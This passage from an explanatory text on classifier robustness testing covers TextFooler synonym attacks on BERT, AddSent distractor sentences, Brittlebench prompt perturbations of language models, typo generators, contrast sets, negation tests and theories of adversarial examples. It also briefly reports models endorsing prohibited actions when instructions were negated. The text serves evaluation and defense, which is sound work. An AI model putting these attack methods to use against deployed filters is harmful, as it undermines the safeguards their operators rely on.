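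In the first step, suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If deleting "charming" lowers this to 0.60, the word's score is the drop, 0.30. If deleting "wonderful" lowers it to 0.30, the prediction changes to "negative", whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.70. The score is then the drop plus the rise, 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, so "wonderful" ranks first.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is tiny by current standards. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset:

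| Dataset | Average length in words | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Sentence pairs (does one follow from the other?) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

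To see how much the ranking contributed, Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the ranking was used. The program still searched for the most damaging synonym for each word, so purely random changes would have lowered accuracy less.

Texts that fooled one model often did not fool another. BERT correctly classified about 88% to 90% of the long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one of two older networks. On the sentence pairs, models got between 49% and 68% right when the attack had targeted a different model. A filter's operator may therefore gain some protection by limiting how many queries outsiders can make.

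The accuracies after the attack count every changed prediction as an error, even when the replacement changed the correct label. For example, replacing "kid" with "girl" doesn't change the correct label of most film reviews, but it can change whether one sentence implies another, since "a kid is running" does not imply "a girl is running".

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang avoided the problem of finding true synonyms by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence at the end. They worked with SQuAD, a collection of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Their main program, AddSent, takes four steps:

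1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a false answer of the right type, here "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar in up to five versions and remove any that contradict the true answer.

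AddSent tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the most harmful one. AddOneSent picks a version at random, without running the model. A third program, AddAny, searches for ten words that mislead the model, whether or not they form a sentence.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one:

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
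|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Average of the four main models | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not tested |

Most of the models' loss occurs with AddOneSent, so an attacker could do serious damage without access to the model. The human score falls under AddSent mostly because the test takes the worst of several attempts. Someone who makes a careless mistake on 3% of questions will get at least one of five versions wrong about 14% of the time, even if the added sentences have no effect. The human score of 89.2 under AddOneSent is therefore the fairer measure of how much the sentences confused people.

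These models failed an invariance test because they were not sensitive enough to meaning. They treated a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as an answer to a question about ABC's domestic distribution because the two share many words.

### Brittlebench and language models as classifiers

When a language model acts as a classifier by answering multiple-choice questions, testers can perturb each question and check whether the chosen option is still correct. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Meta, did this in *Brittlebench*, revised in October 2026, with four groups of changes:

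- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing by GPT-4o changes the vocabulary, the grammar or both.

The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. To check that the original answers remained valid, Romanou and colleagues examined the four riskiest word-level changes: typos, missing function words, split words and merged words. They used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 changed questions with the originals, and it flagged only five as having lost crucial information, for example because the program had split the phrase "greater than". Three experts labeled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94%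 of cases. However, a judge who sees the original can easily recognize its content in a garbled copy. Having people answer the changed questions without seeing the originals would have been a stricter check.

The table shows the loss from the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which makes answers as repeatable as possible.

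| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
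| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest loss, about 21% according to Romanou and colleagues, in Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the eight models. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered its accuracy to 10.7%, far below chance, since most of the questions have four or five options. The model probably often failed to answer in the required format, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the question. Qwen3 8B lost even more in that setting, falling 27.3 points to 49.4%.

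Word-level changes hurt models to a similar degree, whether large or small, commercial or open-weight. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its loss under three of the worst word-level changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, in an analysis that pooled all the questions. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. In 63% of cases, a single change altered the ranking, though one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to do that. Rank correlation measures how much the order moved, and for six models, swapping two neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, close to a single swap, while padding with line breaks gave 0.63. A leaderboard based on one prompt format can therefore mislead anyone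 choosing between models with similar scores.

### Splitting the variance

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the same question gets different results in different versions. Brittlebench separates the two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. Then

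variance of Y = (variance of p across questions) + (average of p(1 − p))

The first term measures item difficulty, and the second measures prompt sensitivity. With four questions, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The variance of p is 0.156 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.094, which add up to 0.25. Prompt sensitivity accounts for 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

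The score was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial models. A score of one half implies a lot of instability. For a model with 80% accuracy, it could mean that the model always answers 64% of the questions correctly, always answers 4% incorrectly, and answers the other 32% correctly in only half of their versions. Average accuracy can hide such changes. When Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in one benchmark's questions, accuracy barely moved for any model, but around fifty of each model's answers changed.

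The score is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Suppose a model ignores the wording completely but answers a hard question correctly in half of its runs. One run for each of ten versions would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the formula would attribute all of it to the wording. The full variance has three parts:

variance of Y = item difficulty + effect of wording + variation between runs

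The last two can't be separated when each version is run only once. Running every version several times would separate them, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment with made-up words. Romanou and colleagues assume that results varied little between runs, which is least certain for the commercial services.

The score also depends on the chosen perturbations. Harsher typos would raise it for every model, so a model's score of one half applies only to this set of perturbations.

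### What counts as a typo

Studies that report results for "typos" often test quite different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes Amazon's testing library, includes a "Butter Fingers" test that imitates hitting a neighboring key. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, treat wrong keys, doubled letters and missing letters as three separate tests. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) model how people type. The amount of damage varies as well:

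| Study | Kind of typo | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Two neighboring letters swapped | One per text |
| Kodavali and Singh | Wrong key, doubled letter or missing letter | 10%, 30% or 50% of words |
| Romanou and colleagues | Simulated typos from a software library | Each word has a 50% chance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Slips on a keyboard | 10%, 40% or 70% of words |

MulTypo, a typo generator by Zhao and colleagues, supports 12 languages. It is more likely to alter longer words, and it never alters a word's first letter, since people rarely mistype it. Any wrong letter it introduces comes from a key directly to the left or right of the correct one, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It doesn't change numbers, whether written as digits or words.

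At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo produced the typos in 15 of the sentences, and a naive generator that ignores the keyboard produced the rest. For English, people accepted an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 naive ones. MulTypo did better in every language except Arabic. Even its typos looked less natural as their number grew, so a test that misspells half of all words is weak evidence of how a classifier handles ordinary users' typos.

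Zhao and colleagues then compared the two generators with real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. The table gives its accuracy in percent when 10% or 70% of the words contained typos:

| Source of typos | Sentence pairs, 10% | Sentence pairs, 70% | Math problems, 10% | Math problems, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive generator | 56.3 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
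| Wikipedia corrections | 57.7 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 38.8 |

The choice of generator made little difference on the sentence pairs, which are a classification task. On heavily corrupted math problems, accuracy was more than three times as high with MulTypo as with the naive generator. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models cope better with realistic typos because similar ones appear in their training data. Another possible explanation is that MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. If the naive generator did not, it may have altered quantities in some math problems, making the original answers wrong. Some of the Wikipedia corrections have a similar flaw, because they replace a word with one that means something else.

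The effect of typos also varies by language. With typos in 10% of the words, the Gemma models' average score over all tasks fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but rose by 2.0% in English. The Qwen models' average score fell by 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. Testing a classifier only on English typos could therefore miss much larger losses in other languages.

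## Testing whether a classifier ignores changes that matter

A sentiment classifier that ignores the word "not" will pass a test that misspells "not", because its prediction won't change. The same serious fault makes it classify "the room was not clean" as positive. This fault, called excessive invariance, means the prediction stays the same when the correct answer changes. A BagNet, an image classifier that ignores where patches are in the image, can have the same fault when the class depends on how the patches are arranged.

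| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | Desired invariance | Excessive invariance |
| Prediction changes | Excessive sensitivity | Desired, if the new prediction is right |

An ordinary invariance test covers only the left column. A classifier scores better on this test the more of its input it ignores, and one that always answers "toucan" gets a perfect score.

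### Replacing the picture but keeping the logits

Most networks discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to find out what they ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that discards nothing. It is invertible, so the exact input can be computed from the output. For a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, such a network has 784 outputs. Ten are the logits, and the classifier doesn't use the other 774.

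This makes it possible to combine two images, such as a 3 and a 7:

1. Run the network on the 3 and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run it on the 7 and keep the unused outputs, z_n.
3. Join the two lists and run the network backwards, which gives x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The new image has the same logits as the 3, so the network still predicts "3" with the same probability. Invertibility guarantees this but doesn't determine what the image looks like. In the experiments, the images looked like the one that supplied the unused outputs, here the 7. The same happened on ImageNet, where the picture showed something else but all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same.

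The invertible network misclassified 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, about as many as VGG-19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%). Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, by using gradients to search for images with nearly the same logits, and found that it too ignored changes that matter.

Ten logits can't uniquely describe 784 pixel values, so many images must share the same logits. Surprisingly, the unused outputs determined which class people saw. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only those outputs, it was more accurate than the original. The network had kept information about the class, much of which it didn't use to classify images.

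### Why cross-entropy training permits this

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it makes no difference which features the network used. Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The left side is all the information the image contains about its label y. The first term on the right is the part contained in the logits, and the second is the part the unused outputs add once the logits are known. Training directly increases only the first term.

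With ten equally common digits, the label contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Suppose every training image has a bright pixel at its edge whose position reveals the digit. A network that uses only this pixel already has all 3.3 bits in its logits. The shape of the digit would supply the same 3.3 bits, so using it as well wouldn't lower the loss.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained networks on such images, and on a second set in which each digit had its own type of background texture. They then removed the pixel or paired the backgrounds with digits at random. The table shows the error rates after that change:

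| Network and training | Pixel removed | Backgrounds randomized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, extended loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

With the extra cue in place, no network made more than 0.6% errors. Guessing would give 90%.

The extended loss adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the digit from the unused outputs, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits. After this training, exchanging the unused outputs of ordinary digits changed only the handwriting style. The remedy is incomplete, since the network still misclassified more than a third of the images when each was missing a single pixel.

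Removing the pixel doesn't change the correct answer, so those errors are cases of excessive sensitivity. Both they and the excessive invariance occur because the network ignores the shape of the digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show the connection with an artificial task. Points in a 500-dimensional space lie on one of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier uses a point's distance from the center to decide which sphere it is on, but leaves 10 of the 500 coordinates out of the calculation. It is almost always right, because those ten typically contribute only 2% of the squared distance.

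For a typical point on the inner sphere, the visible coordinates contribute 0.98 to the squared distance and the hidden ones 0.02. An attacker can raise the hidden part to 0.71, which brings the total to 1.69, or 1.3², and moves the point to the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner". For a point already on the outer sphere, the attacker can shift length from the visible coordinates to the hidden ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". Testing only one of these kinds of change would miss the error that the other exposes.

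### Why a fixed distance limit can force errors

The combined images can differ from the originals in every pixel. Without a limit on the change, finding excessive invariance is trivial: take a correctly classified 8 and any other digit that the network also calls an 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore looked for it within the distance limits that robustness tests use. Their argument has four premises:

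1. The true class of an image is the one that people give it.
2. For each image x, some smallest change turns it into an image of another class. Its size is ε*(x).
3. Simple distances don't match human judgment, so some images of the same class are further from x than ε*(x).
4. Training for robustness with a budget ε requires the same answer for every image within ε of x.

If ε is larger than ε*(x), the perturbation set contains an image of another class, and a network that gives the same answer throughout the set must misclassify that image. If ε is smaller, some images of the same class lie outside the set, and the training doesn't protect them.

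In one ImageNet example, a change with a Euclidean distance of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognize. If the network must keep its label the same for all changes up to a distance of 20, it must give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label. Lowering the limit to 18 avoids this, but the network then doesn't have to withstand the noise.

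A better distance would put every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labeled one.

The conclusion about large budgets follows from logic alone. For small budgets, the argument shows only that errors outside the set remain possible. A perfect classifier would make neither kind of error, so the conflict limits what training with a fixed distance can guarantee, and another method might still produce a classifier that avoids both.

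### The handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program tried small rotations, shifts and changes of size to find the most similar training image of another digit. It then altered the test image to resemble that digit as closely as possible within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

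Forty people labeled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Allowed change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The successful changes in the first row altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. People agreed unanimously on the label for each of 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

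Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the program's images that people had given a new label. The table compares the share on which a network gave that new label with its accuracy under ordinary attacks, which count the original label as correct:

| Network | Ordinary attack, 0.3 | Agrees with people, 0.3 | Ordinary attack, 0.4 | Agrees with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
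| Trained against PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The defended networks did far better on the ordinary attacks but worse on the images whose class had changed. The samples are small, with about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. A network that disagreed with people may also have switched to a third digit instead of keeping its answer.

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes a simple classifier that can ignore changes that matter. Before classifying an image, it turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Raising a black pixel to 0.4 doesn't affect the classifier's output, so it withstands most changes within the perturbation budget. But people can see a gray stroke of brightness 0.4, and a few such strokes can turn a 1 into a 4.

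A network can be proven robust and still ignore changes that matter, because the proof guarantees a constant answer even when the correct label changes. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the images altered by the program at the 0.4 limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. People had changed their label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so a network that never changed its answer would have agreed with them almost exactly as often.

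These networks can still score well on the test set because it contains almost no such in-between digits. MNIST's digits are centered and cleanly drawn, and even a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Only very large changes alter such a feature, so a network that relies on it can be robust to changes far larger than those that make people see another digit.

### Smaller and better-shaped perturbation sets

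One reply is that the MNIST budgets are too large. A change of 0.3 is about 77 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, while the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 levels, a change of 16 could make a cat look like a shower curtain.

Smaller budgets reduce the conflict. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) searched for metamers, images that look different to people but produce nearly the same responses inside a network. A limit of 8/255 made the search much less effective. But the usual budgets aren't entirely safe, since people misread some of the CIFAR-10 images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

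Training a network to resist small changes can also affect how it handles larger ones. MNIST networks trained to resist changes of only 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than undefended networks did.

Another response is to change the kinds of perturbation used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to give the same answer when a digit was slightly rotated and shifted as well as altered within the pixel budget. This made it harder for a network to become robust to very large pixel changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did.

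The proof about distances means that testers can't build a perfect set of changes in practice, but they don't need one. They can use a set that leaves out many harmless changes, as long as people's labels confirm that the changes it includes preserve the class. They can test label-changing edits separately.

### Scrambled sentences

Researchers first tested text classifiers for excessive invariance by destroying the input. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers made 100 scrambled versions of each sentence pair, with no word left in its original position.

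RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, classified 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. It also gave the official label to at least one scrambled version of 98.7% of the pairs. A classifier that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly do the same in 100 attempts, so this figure is weak evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order. A better measure is the share of scrambled versions that kept the correct label, which averaged 70.7% for pairs RoBERTa had originally classified correctly. A classifier that ignored word order completely would reach 100%.

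Two experts labeled 200 scrambled pairs. One gave the official label to 58% of them and the other to 38%. RoBERTa had given it to all 200, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected pairs for which it did. They also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled sentences. This reduced the share of pairs with at least one scrambled version that received the official label from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

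Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of one sentence in examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly. Each task had two equally common classes, so 50% is the level of guessing:

| Task | Correct after shuffling | Correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text imply the other? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
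| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the text answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

In the first row, the models correctly labeled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, so they can use word order when the task requires it.

The other rows are harder to interpret because the original label may still be reasonable. A reader who sees "thrilling performances film the are" can guess that the review is favorable, and swapping two nouns in a review rarely changes whether it is favorable. A scrambled sentence often has no correct label. These results show that the classifiers did not need word order on most examples, which is a weaker finding than showing that they gave wrong answers.

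### Removing almost every word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model's prediction, stopping when any further deletion would change the prediction. This method, called input reduction, is the reverse of an adversarial attack because it changes the input as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same.

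One question about a paragraph was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The program reduced it to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, about two words were left:

| Task | Words left | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs, first implies second | 1.5* | 76.4 | 27.7 |
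| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 1.5* | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a photograph | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

*Average over all sentence pairs.

The models had to give an answer even when the question no longer made sense, so repeating their original answer isn't necessarily an error. Their high confidence is the clearer fault. Feng and colleagues trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, as Sinha and colleagues later did with scrambled ones. After this training, the questions about paragraphs kept an average of 5.0 words when reduced, and the models answered the full questions as accurately as before, but the sentence pairs still shrank to 2.2 words.

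### Contrast sets

A test of excessive invariance is more conclusive if the changed input has a definite new label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits by hand that usually change the correct answer. For example, changing "two" to "three" in "two similarly-colored dogs" makes a true description of a photograph false. The experts didn't see any model's answers, so that their edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes.

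A contrast set contains all the edited versions of one example. Consistency here has a special meaning: the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. These are four of the ten datasets:

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is this argument for or against the claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
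| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is the description of two photographs true? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

People did about equally well on original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to read.

Each film review had one edited version. If the edit reversed the verdict, a model that gave both versions the same answer got exactly one right. The three percentages in the first row imply that the model did this for about 22% of the reviews and almost never got both versions wrong. So in nearly all its failures, its answer didn't change after the edit.

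Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can reveal a classifier's faults but can't prove it has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit. CheckList's directional tests have the same limit.

### Negation, order and facts in newer language models

The models in those experiments are small by current standards, but newer ones still miss the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would do as an answer to the negated question. The last column counts only questions that the model had originally answered correctly:

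| Model | Original questions right | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text questions only) | 39.3% | 71.1% |

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Some repetitions may have a harmless explanation. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat "not" as a mistake.

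The edits also had to be worded carefully. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the tested models, checked 126,756 pairs and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" adds a meaning about time. Three of the researchers labeled 240 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with the model 85% of the time on whether the negation applied to the whole question.

Misreading a negation has more serious consequences when it is part of an instruction. In an audit by Elkins and Chun, described in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

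A model whose answer ignores a negation may still have processed it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models have components that handle negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers favors simple shortcuts. Disabling that late attention greatly improved accuracy on questions with negations. As in the invertible network, the relevant information was present but had too little influence on the answer.

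The results on word order are mixed. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written-out reasoning for competition mathematics problems and asked for the final answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were in random order, and less than 3% when random words replaced them. This invariance is useful if the words alone are enough to identify the answer. Order mattered a great deal when *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to restore scrambled expressions. Of the expressions they could explain well, models restored 18% when no neighboring parts had stayed together and 40% when two neighboring pairs had. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports the opposite fault, in which models lose accuracy when testers reorder parts of the input that should be interchangeable, such as answer options.

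The CounterFact dataset can test whether editing a fact that a model has learned changes only the answers it should. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the edited model should give the new answer to paraphrases of the question, but its answers to the same question about related subjects should stay largely the same.

### Scoring both kinds of change together

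A tester can pair any invariance test with a similar change that should alter the answer:

| Change that should not matter | Matching change that should |
|---|---|
| "The film is now showing" → "nwo showing" | "The film is now showing" → "not showing" |
| Paraphrase a question about Spain | Ask the same question about Portugal |
| Rotate a handwritten 6 by 5 degrees | Rotate it by 180 degrees, which makes it a 9 |
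| Add random noise to a photograph | Replace the object, with the same total change in pixel values |

The two changes should be as similar as possible in size and position. Otherwise, a classifier could pass the test by reacting to every large change and ignoring every small one.

For each original input xᵢ with label yᵢ, let xᵢ⁺ be the version with the same label and xᵢ⁻ the version with a new label yᵢ⁻. The joint score is the share of inputs for which the classifier gets all three right:

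joint score = (1/n) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ⁺) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ⁻) = yᵢ⁻}

The hotel chain's tester might try four short reviews:

| Original | With a typo | With a new meaning | Predictions | All right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were helpful | hepful | unhelpful | positive, positive, negative | Yes |
| The room was clean | claen | not clean | positive, positive, positive | No |
| I would stay here again | agian | never stay here again | positive, negative, negative | No |
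| The bed was uncomfortable | uncomfortabel | comfortable | negative, negative, positive | Yes |

The classifier ignores "not" in the second review and overreacts to a typo in the third. The tester can compare it with a program that always answers "positive":

| | Clean accuracy | Flip rate on typos | Right on new meanings | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel classifier | 100% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
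| Always "positive" | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The program has the better flip rate, but its joint score is zero because a constant answer can't be right for both xᵢ and xᵢ⁻. Random guessing between two classes would score 12.5%. The tester should still report the separate figures, since a joint score of 50% doesn't show whether the classifier reacts too much or too little.

The joint score is reliable only if the edits change the correct label. If a tenth of them leave it unchanged, a perfect classifier scores 90%. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to change an opinion about the food or service. The sample deliberately included many failed edits, and 17% had failed according to other people's labels. Keeping only the pairs that two language models both accepted raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. But the models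 also rejected half of the good edits, so at these rates a tester who needs 500 pairs would have to write about 1,100.

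## Why accurate classifiers fail under small changes

Researchers haven't agreed on why adversarial examples exist, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes in a review of the theories. The main candidates, several of which can be true at once, are that many tiny changes add up, that networks rely on useful but fragile features, that errors under random noise imply errors close to the original input, that robust learning needs more data, and that networks store overlapping features.

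### Many tiny changes add up

The oldest of these explanations comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of an image's color values, z = Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best by raising the values with positive weights and lowering the others. The score then rises by

ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and every value moves by one level out of 255, the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Most image files cannot even store a smaller change.

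Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and each value moves up or down at random, the score typically changes by ε · m · √n, which is only 0.015 here. The change found by search moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' network was much more accurate under heavy noise than under tiny changes found by search.

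The argument applies to a deep network only if the network behaves almost linearly near an image. Goodfellow and colleagues had indirect evidence that it does. Their one-step attack, FGSM, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It also made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits. When that network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

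*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. A network built from ReLU units is exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bends at their borders. Taken literally, the linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region, but the FGSM direction crossed more borders than random directions did. This result refutes exact linearity but not the weaker claim that small effects accumulate, because a function can bend many times and still increase steadily.

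More importantly, the explanation overlooks that differences between classes also add up over many pixels. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes CIFAR-10-sized images that are either all black or all white, with values near −1 or +1 and a little noise. A linear classifier that adds up all 3,072 values still classifies them correctly when every value changes by up to 0.9. A linear score in many dimensions is therefore fragile only if it puts a lot of weight on values or patterns that barely differ between the classes. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes this point geometrically: the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it passes close to the images along directions in which images hardly vary.

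Researchers can use untrained networks to separate the linear explanation from those that depend on data, because these networks have random weights and have learned no features. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews proofs that such networks also have adversarial examples. For fully connected networks, the distance from an input to an adversarial example is roughly the input's length divided by √n, where n is the number of input values. For a 224×224 RGB image, that is about 1/388 of its length. Networks can therefore be fragile without learned features, though these features may still cause much of the fragility in trained networks.

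### Useful features that break easily

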